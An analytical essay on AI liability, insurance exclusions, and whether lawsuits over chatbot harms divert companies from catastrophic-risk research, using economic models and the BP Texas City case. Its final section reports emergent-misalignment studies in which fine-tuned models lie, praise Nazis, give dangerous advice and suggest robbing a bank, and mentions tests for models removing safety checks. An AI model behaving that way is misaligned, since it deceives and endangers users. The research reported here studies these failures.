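Bankruptcy costs a company's owners more than its present assets, because they also lose the profits it would have earned later. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric included this motive to avoid bankruptcy in an economic model of accidents in 2017, and Trout relies on their work. Suppose the company in the worked example has future profits worth $1 trillion in addition to its $500 billion in assets. A judgment that bankrupts the company then costs the owners $1.5 trillion, and the expected legal cost triples to $750 million. The second programme now saves $75 million, which is still less than the $100 million it costs.

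However, a catastrophe that killed two million people might destroy the company even without a lawsuit, because customers could leave or the government could shut it down. A court would then have nothing left to take, so the expected legal cost of the catastrophe would be zero.

The company would still have a stronger reason to prevent the disaster, because winning in court would no longer save it. It would face a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $1.5 trillion, and cutting that chance by a tenth would be worth $150 million, so it would pay for the second programme out of self-interest. But it would not pay more than $150 million for a reduction in risk worth $2 billion to society, so a weaker form of the underprovision claim still holds.

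An AI company can be hurt by an accident it didn't cause. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI system could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Developers therefore share an interest in safety, but each would bear only part of the damage its own accident did to the industry.

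The survival motive can also work against safety. In the Evans and Gilpatric model, a company can fail because of an accident or because its business does badly, and spending on precautions makes business failure more likely. The company may take more care than society would want if accidents are the main threat to its survival, but it takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take if the main threat is poor profits.

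This could easily happen in the worked example, where the second programme reduces the yearly chance of destruction by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If the programme also delayed a new model, and the delay raised the chance of commercial failure by the same amount, the company would be no safer from its own point of view and would have spent $100 million.

Trout thinks many AI start-ups fear falling behind competitors more than they fear a rare disaster. He cites studies that link low profit margins with less safe products and more workplace injuries, although a shortage of money could explain those findings even if the companies weren't worried about survival. Zvi reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using its AI to build better AI, which fits Trout's view.

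Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, so they assumed that precautions cost a company money without increasing its sales. That is a fair assumption for most work on catastrophic risk, but a poor one for work on reducing hallucinations, which also makes the product sell better.

### Can the large developers pay?

Weil considers developers' inability to pay the central problem because he thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. Trout initially agreed but changed his mind after looking at the developers' finances.

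Trout asked whether each developer could pay a sudden $20 billion liability, since that is about the most any company can insure itself for. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, as each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. xAI probably could, because Elon Musk backed it. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have had to raise the money from nervous investors. He expected smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere to go bankrupt.

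The two uncertain cases, Anthropic and OpenAI, now appear to be worth far more than the valuations Trout used, which were about $60 billion and $300 billion. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI was reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The smaller start-ups may still be in the position Trout described.

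Cash is a better guide than market value to what a company could pay after a disaster, because the share price would collapse. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to company figures quoted by Zvi. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company expected another $79.4 billion from the share sale. Together these come to about $211 billion, more than ten times the liability in Trout's test.

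Cloud suppliers also have claims on that money. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, according to a figure Zvi quotes, and it cannot cancel most of those contracts. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) puts the total at $475 billion. In a bankruptcy, the suppliers would compete with the victims for payment. The $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 overstates its financial trouble, because $72 billion of it came from accounting changes in the value of its financing. A $20 billion judgment would hurt the company badly but should not bankrupt it.

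Trout's conclusion about the large developers is therefore stronger now than when he reached it. He infers that limited assets matter less than other distortions, including the race for market share, spillovers from safety research and overconfidence. As part of his case, he asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. His gut answer is no.

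That seems right for a $20 billion liability, but it doesn't apply to Weil's example of an uninsurable harm, the death of a million people. At $10 million each, those deaths would cost $10 trillion, 500 times the amount in Trout's test and more than seven times Anthropic's market value on its first day of trading. Trout chose $20 billion to find out what insurance could correct, and he does not claim that any developer could pay for a disaster on Weil's scale.

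Whether Weil or Trout is right about the main problem depends on where most of the expected harm lies. If a $20 trillion catastrophe has a 0.1% chance each year, $100 billion disasters would have to happen every five years to cause as much expected harm. In that case, Weil is right that limited assets are the main reason liability fails. If the catastrophe is a thousand times less likely, a $100 billion disaster once in 5,000 years would match it, and the distortions Trout describes would matter more.

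## What insurers charge for and what they exclude

Insurance could make a company pay for a catastrophe in advance, because premiums are due every year whether or not anything goes wrong. The company in the worked example has no financial reason to care about harm beyond its $500 billion in assets, but an insurer that had promised to pay for that harm would charge for it. As of late 2026, insurers do not sell AI developers insurance on anything near that scale, and many are also pulling back from covering ordinary product harms.

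### How insurers set a premium

To set a premium, an insurer uses past claims to estimate the loss it expects from each customer. It then adds its running costs, its profit and a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong or many customers claim in the same year.

Suppose 10,000 businesses each insure against a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, or $10,000 per customer. If the accidents are independent, the number of claims will usually be close to 100, and an insurer that can pay 130 claims will have enough money in more than 99% of years. To do that, it has to hold $30 million beyond the claims it expects. If holding that money costs 5% a year, it adds only $150 to each customer's premium.

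An insurer that receives a hundred claims a year can also check whether customers who took a precaution claimed less often, and charge them less if they did. It can learn almost nothing this way about rare disasters. A developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would go ten years without one about 99% of the time, and a developer ten times safer would do so 99.9% of the time. An insurer could not distinguish the two by their claims, so it would need other evidence before it could charge the safer one less.

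### When thousands of customers use the same model

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model and their losses can only come from a fault in it. The yearly chance of a loss is still 1%, but if the fault appears, every business claims at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now has to be able to pay $10 billion, which means holding $9.9 billion beyond expected claims. At 5%, that costs $495 million a year and raises the premium from $10,150 to $59,500 per customer, before running costs and profit.

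Few businesses would pay that much to avoid an average loss of $10,000 a year. Real insurers can lower the price by pooling the risk with unrelated ones and buying insurance of their own, but this stops working when the loss is large for the whole industry. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

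A shared fault also weakens the reward for care. If the developer made the fault 10% less likely, each customer's premium would fall by about $1,000, the same as for independent accidents. That is about 10% of the premium for independent accidents but less than 2% of the larger premium for a shared fault. The saving would go to the customers, who cannot fix the model, and would reach the developer only if customers were willing to pay more for a safer one.

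A white paper from Privcore describes similar limits on coverage. It sorts the harms of generative AI into four categories. Privcore expects insurers to cover the first two, while coverage for the third may be less affordable. The fourth consists of many expensive, closely related claims and may fail the usual tests of whether a risk is insurable.

Some product harms fall on the uninsurable side of that line. Product harms are frequent but only partly independent, because the same model can make the same mistake for everyone. An article in the National Law Review contrasts an employee's bad email, which reaches one customer, with a chatbot's bad answer, which may reach thousands. This helps explain why insurers are nervous about false statements and faulty advice as well as disasters.

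### The exclusions of 2026

Insurers already carry much AI risk that they never meant to take on. The industry calls it silent cover when an ordinary business policy neither includes nor excludes losses caused by AI, so the insurer may have to pay for them. Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, gave the same figure in a July 2026 report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) cites the report's conclusion that these risks are "largely unpriced", but also the view of some people in the industry that such warnings are overblown and help to sell new AI policies. If the risk is unpriced, a careful business pays the same premium as a careless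 one, so silent cover creates moral hazard and gives no one a reason to take more care.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover injuries and other harm to outsiders. Most American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the office introduced three optional AI exclusions for these policies.

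| Form | What it removes when generative AI is involved | A claim it could shut out |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some privacy claims | A customer follows a chatbot's instructions and is hurt, or a chatbot defames a stranger |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A chatbot defames a stranger |
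| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the part of the policy that covers products sold and work completed | A product sold with faulty AI-written instructions injures its buyer |

All three remove cover for product harms, but only the first two also exclude claims over false statements like the one in Wolf River's suit against Google. An insurer that uses CG 40 48 can refuse defamation claims while still covering physical injuries. The wording is broad, because an injury can "arise out of" generative AI even if AI was only one of its causes. Some insurers want to go further. W. R. Berkley's version would exclude claims tied to any actual or alleged use of AI, including products that merely contain it, according to AI Central.

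Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That number overstates how much coverage insurers have withdrawn. Insurers file their wording state by state, so one company's exclusion can appear many times. They may also file an exclusion without using it. AIG, for example, told regulators that it had no plans to apply its exclusions and only wanted the option. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited and says businesses should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, which insurers can also apply to AI claims.

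Competition may slow the spread of these exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise its clients to avoid any insurer that did. Other policies may not fill the gap. Cyber insurance usually excludes bodily injury, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*, so it would be of little use to a business whose chatbot had contributed to a death.

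### Policies written for AI

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, offers a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, backs AIUC and has offered cover for losses from hallucinations since 2025. A $50 million payout could matter to a business that uses a chatbot, but Anthropic's copyright settlement was 30 times as large.

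Bloomberg Law found that some of these policies cover only a model that the buyer has named in advance and uses for the stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer cannot explain, and a large language model would be hard to explain. An AI agent that did something its owner had never planned could fall outside either kind of policy.

Underwriters often price these policies by using simulations to estimate how likely the system is to make errors, which spares them from waiting for years of claims. Hindustan Times describes this as a de facto audit of the technology. It is the closest the market comes to a premium that rewards care, but it mostly rewards accuracy. A developer could do very well on a test of how often its model gives customers wrong answers without having done anything to stop the model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

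Large developers want far more cover than they can get. By October 2025 OpenAI had reportedly secured up to about $300 million for emerging AI risks, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the figure was disputed. A year later George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover for such liabilities, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Lewin-Smith has a commercial interest in this claim, but Anthropic has told investors much the same thing.

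### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the registration document for its share sale on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned of a catastrophe too large for the whole insurance industry and wrote that insurers might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An insurer with enough money would still need the expertise to estimate the risk before it could charge for it.

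The National Law Review reports that Anthropic also described the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to get some coverage on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies selling shares have good reason to list every danger they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out. The warning is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic has tried to buy it.

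The filing includes a past loss, the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini*. Anthropic had paid $300 million by the end of 2025 and still listed $1.2 billion as a current liability in June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. It is unclear how much of the total the insurers will pay.

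CursDeGuvernare also reports that some of Anthropic's contracts promise compensation without an upper limit, including agreements with outside evaluators of its models and contracts that cover customers' intellectual property claims. The customer contracts shift the cost of those claims from the business that uses a model to the company that built it.

### Losses that stay with the developer

When a policy excludes product harms, its premium no longer gives the company a reason to prevent them, but the company also has to pay for them itself. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that bearing the full damages could push companies towards safer AI.

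Whether she is right depends on how well insurers would have priced the risk. The company in the worked example can spend $100 million a year on a programme that cuts its product harms by $200 million. Without insurance, the company would save the full $200 million. With full insurance and a premium based only on revenue, it would save nothing and have no legal reason to pay for the programme, at least until the insurer noticed the lower claims. A perfectly informed insurer would cut the premium by $200 million, which would give the company the same incentive as having no insurance, but not a stronger one.

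So for a developer rich enough to pay, losing its insurance may strengthen the pressure to prevent product harms. An uninsured small business with a faulty chatbot may have less reason to be careful, because it may be unable to pay a court judgment. Such businesses may also ask AI developers for promises of compensation like Anthropic's, which would shift more of the cost of ordinary harms back to the developers.

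A developer without insurance against a catastrophe pays no premium for that risk in advance, and it still can't lose more than its assets. The exclusions may therefore widen the gap between what developers pay for product harms and what they pay for catastrophic risk, even though the premiums insurers charge today have little to do with either.

Trout expects large developers to respond by using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance in 2025 that would draw on the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A captive can help a company set money aside, but its assessment of how dangerous the company's work is would hardly be independent.

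### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Cyber insurance is the best precedent for judging the argument that insurers could do more. Insurers have sold it for more than two decades, and cyber risk, like AI risk, changes quickly and often goes unreported. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance largely failed to reduce customers' exposure to attacks, and they expect AI insurance to do worse.

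Part of the trouble was a lack of data. American companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other incidents, and many kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Early policies therefore covered mainly data breaches. Insurers later covered more kinds of attack and built up records, but attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, insurers were surprised by a surge in claims for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

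Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were careful. Their long questionnaires could show that a company used encryption, but often not whether the encryption was set up properly. Closer inspections would have annoyed customers, who could go to a competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often got no discount. Insurers required common protections such as firewalls, but they had little good evidence about which ones worked best.

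Insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation after an attack. Some of those lawyers did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been missing, because a plaintiff might use the record in court, and this made the evidence harder for insurers to collect. Leaving out these details reduces the insurer's bill without making the next attack any less likely. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurance could likewise lead to legal advice and symbolic safeguards instead of safer systems.

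David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, said that if a company reported a safety problem internally under the industry's voluntary agreement on controls, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to refuse cover for its directors. Sacks saw this as a way to help enforce the agreement, but it could just as easily make directors prefer that nobody write such reports.

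Schwarcz and Wolff think insurance can work for some AI risks, such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to model well. They are more pessimistic about insurance for chatbots that miss signs of suicidal intent, agents that place unwanted orders, and attacks using chemical or biological weapons. Their evidence is strong on how cyber insurers set prices but weaker on the effect of insurance, because they do not compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones.

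Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, disputes much of this. He has a stake because he joined AIUC, which competes to help insurers price AI risk and would gain if companies and governments accepted his argument. He says he finished the research before he joined and AIUC did not pay for it.

According to Trout, cyber insurers have learned from their early mistakes. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, helped by cloud companies that already hold much of the information. They have also agreed on some protections to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout thinks AI insurers could do something similar by attacking a live system to see how it fails, which is far cheaper than doing the same to a nuclear reactor. He thinks the lack of past claims would then matter less than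 it seems, though he accepts that AI's rapid change is a real difficulty.

He also defends crude pricing, arguing that cyber insurance's profits suggest revenue and industry predict total losses fairly well. A premium based on a company's size also rises as it does more business, so it discourages some risky activity even if it ignores precautions. This is a fair point, but profits show only that insurers charged enough to cover claims, which they could have done without customers' security improving. Such a premium would give an AI developer a reason to grow more slowly, but not to do more safety research of any kind.

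Trout's case for insurance is strongest for the risks that insurers now avoid. He finds that insurance and the threat of lawsuits both add less where a company's customers already punish carelessness. Insurers cannot rely on many claims to even out their losses from catastrophes, so their best protection is to study the danger, monitor the companies they insure and insist on safeguards. He argues that they can do this quite well when they know what they are covering, as in the early pricing of nuclear accidents.

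However, Trout does not expect insurers to take on such risks unprompted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, they quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Building projects stalled because bank loans often required that cover, and the American government had to step in. Trout thinks an AI catastrophe could produce a similar retreat, and that merely warning insurers beforehand would lead them to write more exclusions. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to insure one another and, if that fails, to make catastrophe cover compulsory.

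## How a company divides its safety effort when some harms cost it more than others

Courts, regulators and insurers give a large AI developer a stronger reason to prevent product harms than to prevent a catastrophe. The effect on catastrophic-risk research depends on how the two kinds of work interact inside the company. The worked example ignored this by assuming that each safety programme cost $100 million whether or not the company bought the other. But a real company may have to staff both from the same small group of researchers.

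### Teachers, tests and builders

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to concentrate on what the tests covered and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factories that pay by the piece can have the same problem, since workers may produce more goods of worse quality or stop maintaining the machines.

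The opponents are right if an hour of test practice makes it harder to fit in other teaching. The tasks are then substitutes, and a bigger bonus for test scores pulls effort away from the rest. If test practice instead makes the other teaching easier, perhaps because pupils who read fluently learn to argue sooner, the tasks are complements, and the bonus increases effort on both.

An employer who cannot measure the second task cannot reward it directly, but when the tasks are substitutes, the employer can protect it by cutting the bonus for the first task, sometimes to nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder trying to earn the bonus would have less time for courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to measure. The explanation assumes that people like the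 job up to a point, so they will do some work without a bonus.

Employers can also give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another should get the rest.

### A company with two kinds of safety work

Now put the company in the teacher's place. Let e1 be its effort on product safety and e2 its effort on catastrophic-risk research. Let b1 and b2 be what the company gains from each unit of that effort. The first reward, b1, includes the lawsuits, fines and premiums it avoids, along with any customers it wins. The second, b2, includes the small legal saving from a lower risk of catastrophe, the company's wish to survive, and whatever its founders and staff care about for its own sake. The cost of both kinds of work together is

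Cost = e1²/2 + e2²/2 + g·e1·e2

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the one before, as it would if a company hired the easiest recruits first. The last term is the interaction between the two kinds of work. Doing more of one makes the other more expensive if g is positive and cheaper if g is negative.

The company adds effort of each kind until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

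b1 = e1 + g·e2

b2 = e2 + g·e1

The first equation gives e1 = b1 − g·e2. Substituting that into the second gives b2 = e2 + g·b1 − g²·e2, and rearranging gives

e2 = (b2 − g·b1) / (1 − g²)

This holds for g between −1 and 1. Effort cannot be negative, so if the formula gives a number below zero, the company does no catastrophic-risk research. The table keeps b2 at 1 and raises only the reward for product safety.

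| | Research (e2) when b1 = 2 | Research when b1 = 3 | Research when b1 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.25 (the work competes) | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0 |
| g = 0 (no interaction) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g = −0.25 (the work helps) | 1.6 | 1.87 | 2.13 |

In the top row, doubling the reward for product safety (b1) raises product-safety effort from 1.87 to 4 and ends the catastrophic-risk research, even though the research is worth as much to the company (b2) as before. The research stops once g × b1 reaches b2, so a company with stronger reasons of its own to do the research will continue it at higher values of b1. If b2 were 2 instead of 1, the same company would still do 1.07 units of research when b1 is 4.

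Diversion requires a positive g, but underprovision can occur even when g is zero or negative. Suppose society gains 10 from each unit of catastrophic-risk research, ten times what the company gains, and values product safety at 4, the same as the company does at the right-hand end of the table. With g = 0, society would want 10 units of research and the company does 1. With g = −0.25, society would want 11.7 and the company does 2.13. Liability for product harms increases research in the second case, but the company still does less than a fifth of what society would want.

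These numbers are all invented, and a real company's g would be hard to measure. Its sign matters more than its size, and we can say something about what would make it positive or negative.

### What would make the two kinds of work compete

A shortage of researchers or computing power would make g positive until the company could get more. If the people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities spend the month on a chatbot's false statements, those tests have to wait or be done by someone less experienced. Computing power is hard to add quickly because companies usually reserve it long in advance. For a start-up with a fixed sum in the bank, limited money has the same effect.

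If the company can hire for each kind of work separately, g is close to zero. Lawyers who handle complaints and engineers who add links to sources would not otherwise be studying whether a model might deceive its developers. The company in the first section, which hired fifty people to make its chatbot accurate and left its twenty catastrophic-risk researchers alone, had a g of zero.

A negative g means the two kinds of work share methods, so progress on one makes the other cheaper. A technique that made a model follow instructions more reliably might reduce both its bad advice and the risk of losing control of it. How often this happens is a technical question with its own evidence.

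The direction of liability's effect on catastrophic-risk research can also change over time. Work prompted by a lawsuit this month has to compete with that research for the staff and computers the company already has. Within two years the company can recruit and train people and buy more computing power, and the conflict may disappear. Diversion is therefore more plausible as a short-term effect of a sudden wave of claims than as a permanent effect of liability. A temporary loss could still matter if the missed research was needed before the next model came out.

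Dividing product safety and catastrophic-risk research between two teams, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest for workers' tasks, would stop a researcher from neglecting one for the other, but an executive could still move computing power between the teams. To prevent that, the catastrophic-risk team would need a budget that the executive could not easily redirect.

If g is positive, weakening liability for product harms would increase catastrophic-risk research, just as dropping the builder's bonus protects the quality of the work. But it would reduce product safety much more than rewarding the research directly would. With g = 0.25, cutting the incentive for product safety, b1, from 4 to 2 adds 0.53 units of research and removes 2.13 units of product safety, or four units lost for each unit gained. Leaving b1 at 4 and raising the incentive for research, b2, from 1 to 2 adds 1.07 units of research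 and removes only 0.27 units of product safety. So even somebody who accepts the diversion claim has little reason to shield AI companies from defamation suits, if there is some way to reward the research.

When g is negative, the advice reverses. More product-safety work then also leads to some catastrophic-risk research, so there is a case for charging companies more than the harm their products do.

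### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, while faulty instruments showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and a 1950s vent stack released the liquid into the open air, where it formed a vapour cloud. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the cloud. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around trailers that BP had placed nearby, and injured about 180 people.

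The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, examined BP's approach to safety. At the CSB's urging, BP also set up a panel to examine it, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker.

The Baker Panel's report relies on a distinction between personal safety and process safety, which resembles the one between product harm and catastrophic risk. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which are much rarer and can kill many people, including neighbours. BP had worked hard on personal safety and improved it considerably. According to the panel, BP then took its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was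 acceptable too, and other companies made the same mistake.

BP's incentives followed the same pattern. The CSB found that cost targets made up 50% of the refinery's bonus scheme and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the scheme's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which counted a death the same as any other injury. The refinery's process-safety group tracked its own figures, such as the share of required fixes completed, but these did not affect bonuses.

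The results look much like the top row of the table. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a senior executive that its injury rate was the best ever. That year, staff completed 79% of process-safety fixes on target, down from 95% in 2002, and the manager responsible said the figure had fallen since BP took it out of the bonus formula. Leaks and other escapes of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Consultants who surveyed the workforce heard that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a disaster. The consultants noted that injuries counted against the manager in charge at the time, while the consequences of neglecting equipment might fall on a successor.

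However, the fall from 95% to 79% is weaker evidence for diversion than it appears. BP had removed the reward for process safety. In the model, this is a cut in b2, which reduces e2 whatever the sign of g. The fall would support the diversion claim only if it came from a stronger reward for preventing injuries. The closest evidence for that is the Baker Panel's remark that BP's head office had launched so many well-meant initiatives that they overloaded refinery staff. The panel thought this might have undermined process safety. But the panel was describing initiatives in general, not only campaigns against injuries.

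Cost-cutting probably did more damage than either. BP's chief executive had set a target of cutting costs 25% from their 1998 level, and the refinery came close to meeting it. BP ordered another 25% cut for 2005, although the refinery's leader persuaded it to drop part of the cut. The CSB listed cost-cutting and pressure to produce first among its organisational findings. The Baker Panel did not investigate the cause of the accident, and it could not tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to save costs. Even if the refinery had ignored injury rates, it would still have been short of money for repairs. Building more capable models is a similar third task for an AI company, and it may compete with catastrophic-risk research for people and computing power far more than work on false statements does.

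The injury rate also misled BP's executives, who considered intervening at Texas City but decided against it because the rate had improved. The model leaves out this kind of mistake because it assumes that a company knows how much research it is doing and what that research is worth. A developer whose chatbot makes fewer false statements every year, and which loses fewer lawsuits, might similarly become confident that its models won't cause a disaster. It could then do too little catastrophic-risk research even when g is zero.

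### How much of this applies to liability

BP's managers chose the injury rate as a target themselves, rather than having it imposed by a court or priced by an insurer. Texas City is therefore good evidence of how an organisation behaves when it rewards one kind of safety and not another, but weak evidence of whether legal liability would have the same effect. A company can respond to a lawsuit by paying, settling or rewriting its warnings, without giving any engineer a new target.

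The case connects to the law most directly through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety. The CSB found that OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates and so gave less attention to rare disasters. Few of its inspectors were trained to examine a complex plant. In 1992, when Amoco owned the refinery, OSHA cited a similar vent system there as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. After the explosion OSHA found 301 wilful violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history and about 2% of the refinery's profit in the previous year.

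The regulator had the same problem as the company, because inspectors have limited time and injuries are easy to count. An AI regulator with a small staff could likewise spend most of its time on chatbots, because people file complaints about them.

BP also had an easier problem than AI developers do because engineers already knew how to prevent the explosion. The same stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years, and BP engineers had proposed a safer design in 2002. BP could also have based rewards for process safety on figures it already collected, whereas there is no established count of unfinished fixes for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

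The refining and chemical industries later tried to make the neglected task easier to measure. A voluntary code sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers, from accidents that have already happened to early signs of trouble. In a later review, the CSB welcomed the code but noted that only the first two tiers are standardised as rates, so only those can be compared between companies. Even after a disaster, the industry found it easier to agree on how to count accidents than warnings. Progress elsewhere has been substantial, with 25 of the agency's 26 recommendations from the explosion closed by April 2025, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

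### Customers who want fewer false answers

The model treats b1 as a single number, although it has at least two sources. Customers pay more for a chatbot that gets things right, and lawsuits cost more when it gets things wrong. The company responds to the total, so isolating the effect of liability requires separating the two parts.

The company in the top row has g = 0.25, b2 = 1 and b1 = 4. If customers account for 3.5 of the 4 and lawsuits for 0.5, the company would do 0.13 units of catastrophic-risk research without lawsuits. If customers account for 1 and lawsuits for 3, it would do 0.8 units without lawsuits. In both cases, lawsuits have displaced all of that research, and the company puts 4 units of effort into product safety and none into catastrophic-risk research. Even a detailed account of how an AI company spends its safety budget could not distinguish the two cases.

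Customers probably matter a great deal, because users notice wrong answers and a business can test a model on its own documents before signing a contract. Trout's view that customers already punish carelessness comes mainly from economic theory, which does not show how much AI customers will pay for accuracy. If he is right about customers, and also right that the market does little about catastrophes that fall on third parties, the two kinds of safety work would be unbalanced even without lawsuits, and removing product liability would do little to correct this. Competition might also be a more important cause than liability, since Trout thinks the race for market share leads AI companies to unbalance their research.

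The explanation is weaker for faults that customers can't see. One distortion Trout lists in such markets is that buyers often know less about a product's risks than the seller does. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may never learn that the answer was wrong, or may learn too late to blame the chatbot. Customers can also want things that are bad for them. If lonely users prefer a chatbot that agrees with everything they say, the market rewards the behaviour that the Raines accuse OpenAI of, and a lawsuit may be the main reason to change it.

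False statements about people and firms that are not customers, such as Wolf River Electric, offer a better test of whether liability drives safety work. Google's users have some interest in accurate summaries, but few would notice an invented lawsuit against a company in Minnesota. If Google has begun to check accusations against named people and firms more carefully than other claims that are equally hard to verify, the threat of defamation suits is a likelier reason than customer demand. That would show only that liability increases product-safety work, not that it takes effort away from catastrophic-risk research.

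## Whether work on product harms also reduces catastrophic risk

The argument's fourth step is that effort spent on product harms does little to reduce catastrophic risk. If that is wrong, lawsuits over chatbots also provide some protection against disaster, which would push g below zero. Weil's method of setting damages also requires some overlap of this kind. The overlap depends on the work, since some of it changes how a model behaves everywhere, while some changes only who uses the model or which outputs they see.

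Researchers test for catastrophic risk indirectly, by checking whether a model gives malicious answers to open-ended questions, removes safety checks that get in its way, or leaks information when it works as an agent. A model could pass all of these tests and still be dangerous.

### Narrow faults that spread

The best reason to expect an overlap is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They took OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model and trained it further on a small set of examples in which a user asked for help with a program and got code with a security hole and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to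 do with code. About 20% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on secure code had no such effect, and in those tests neither did training on the same insecure code when users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

Bad advice is closer than insecure code to the harms people sue over. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each set of answers and gave them 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced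 broad misalignment, and the correct sets did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

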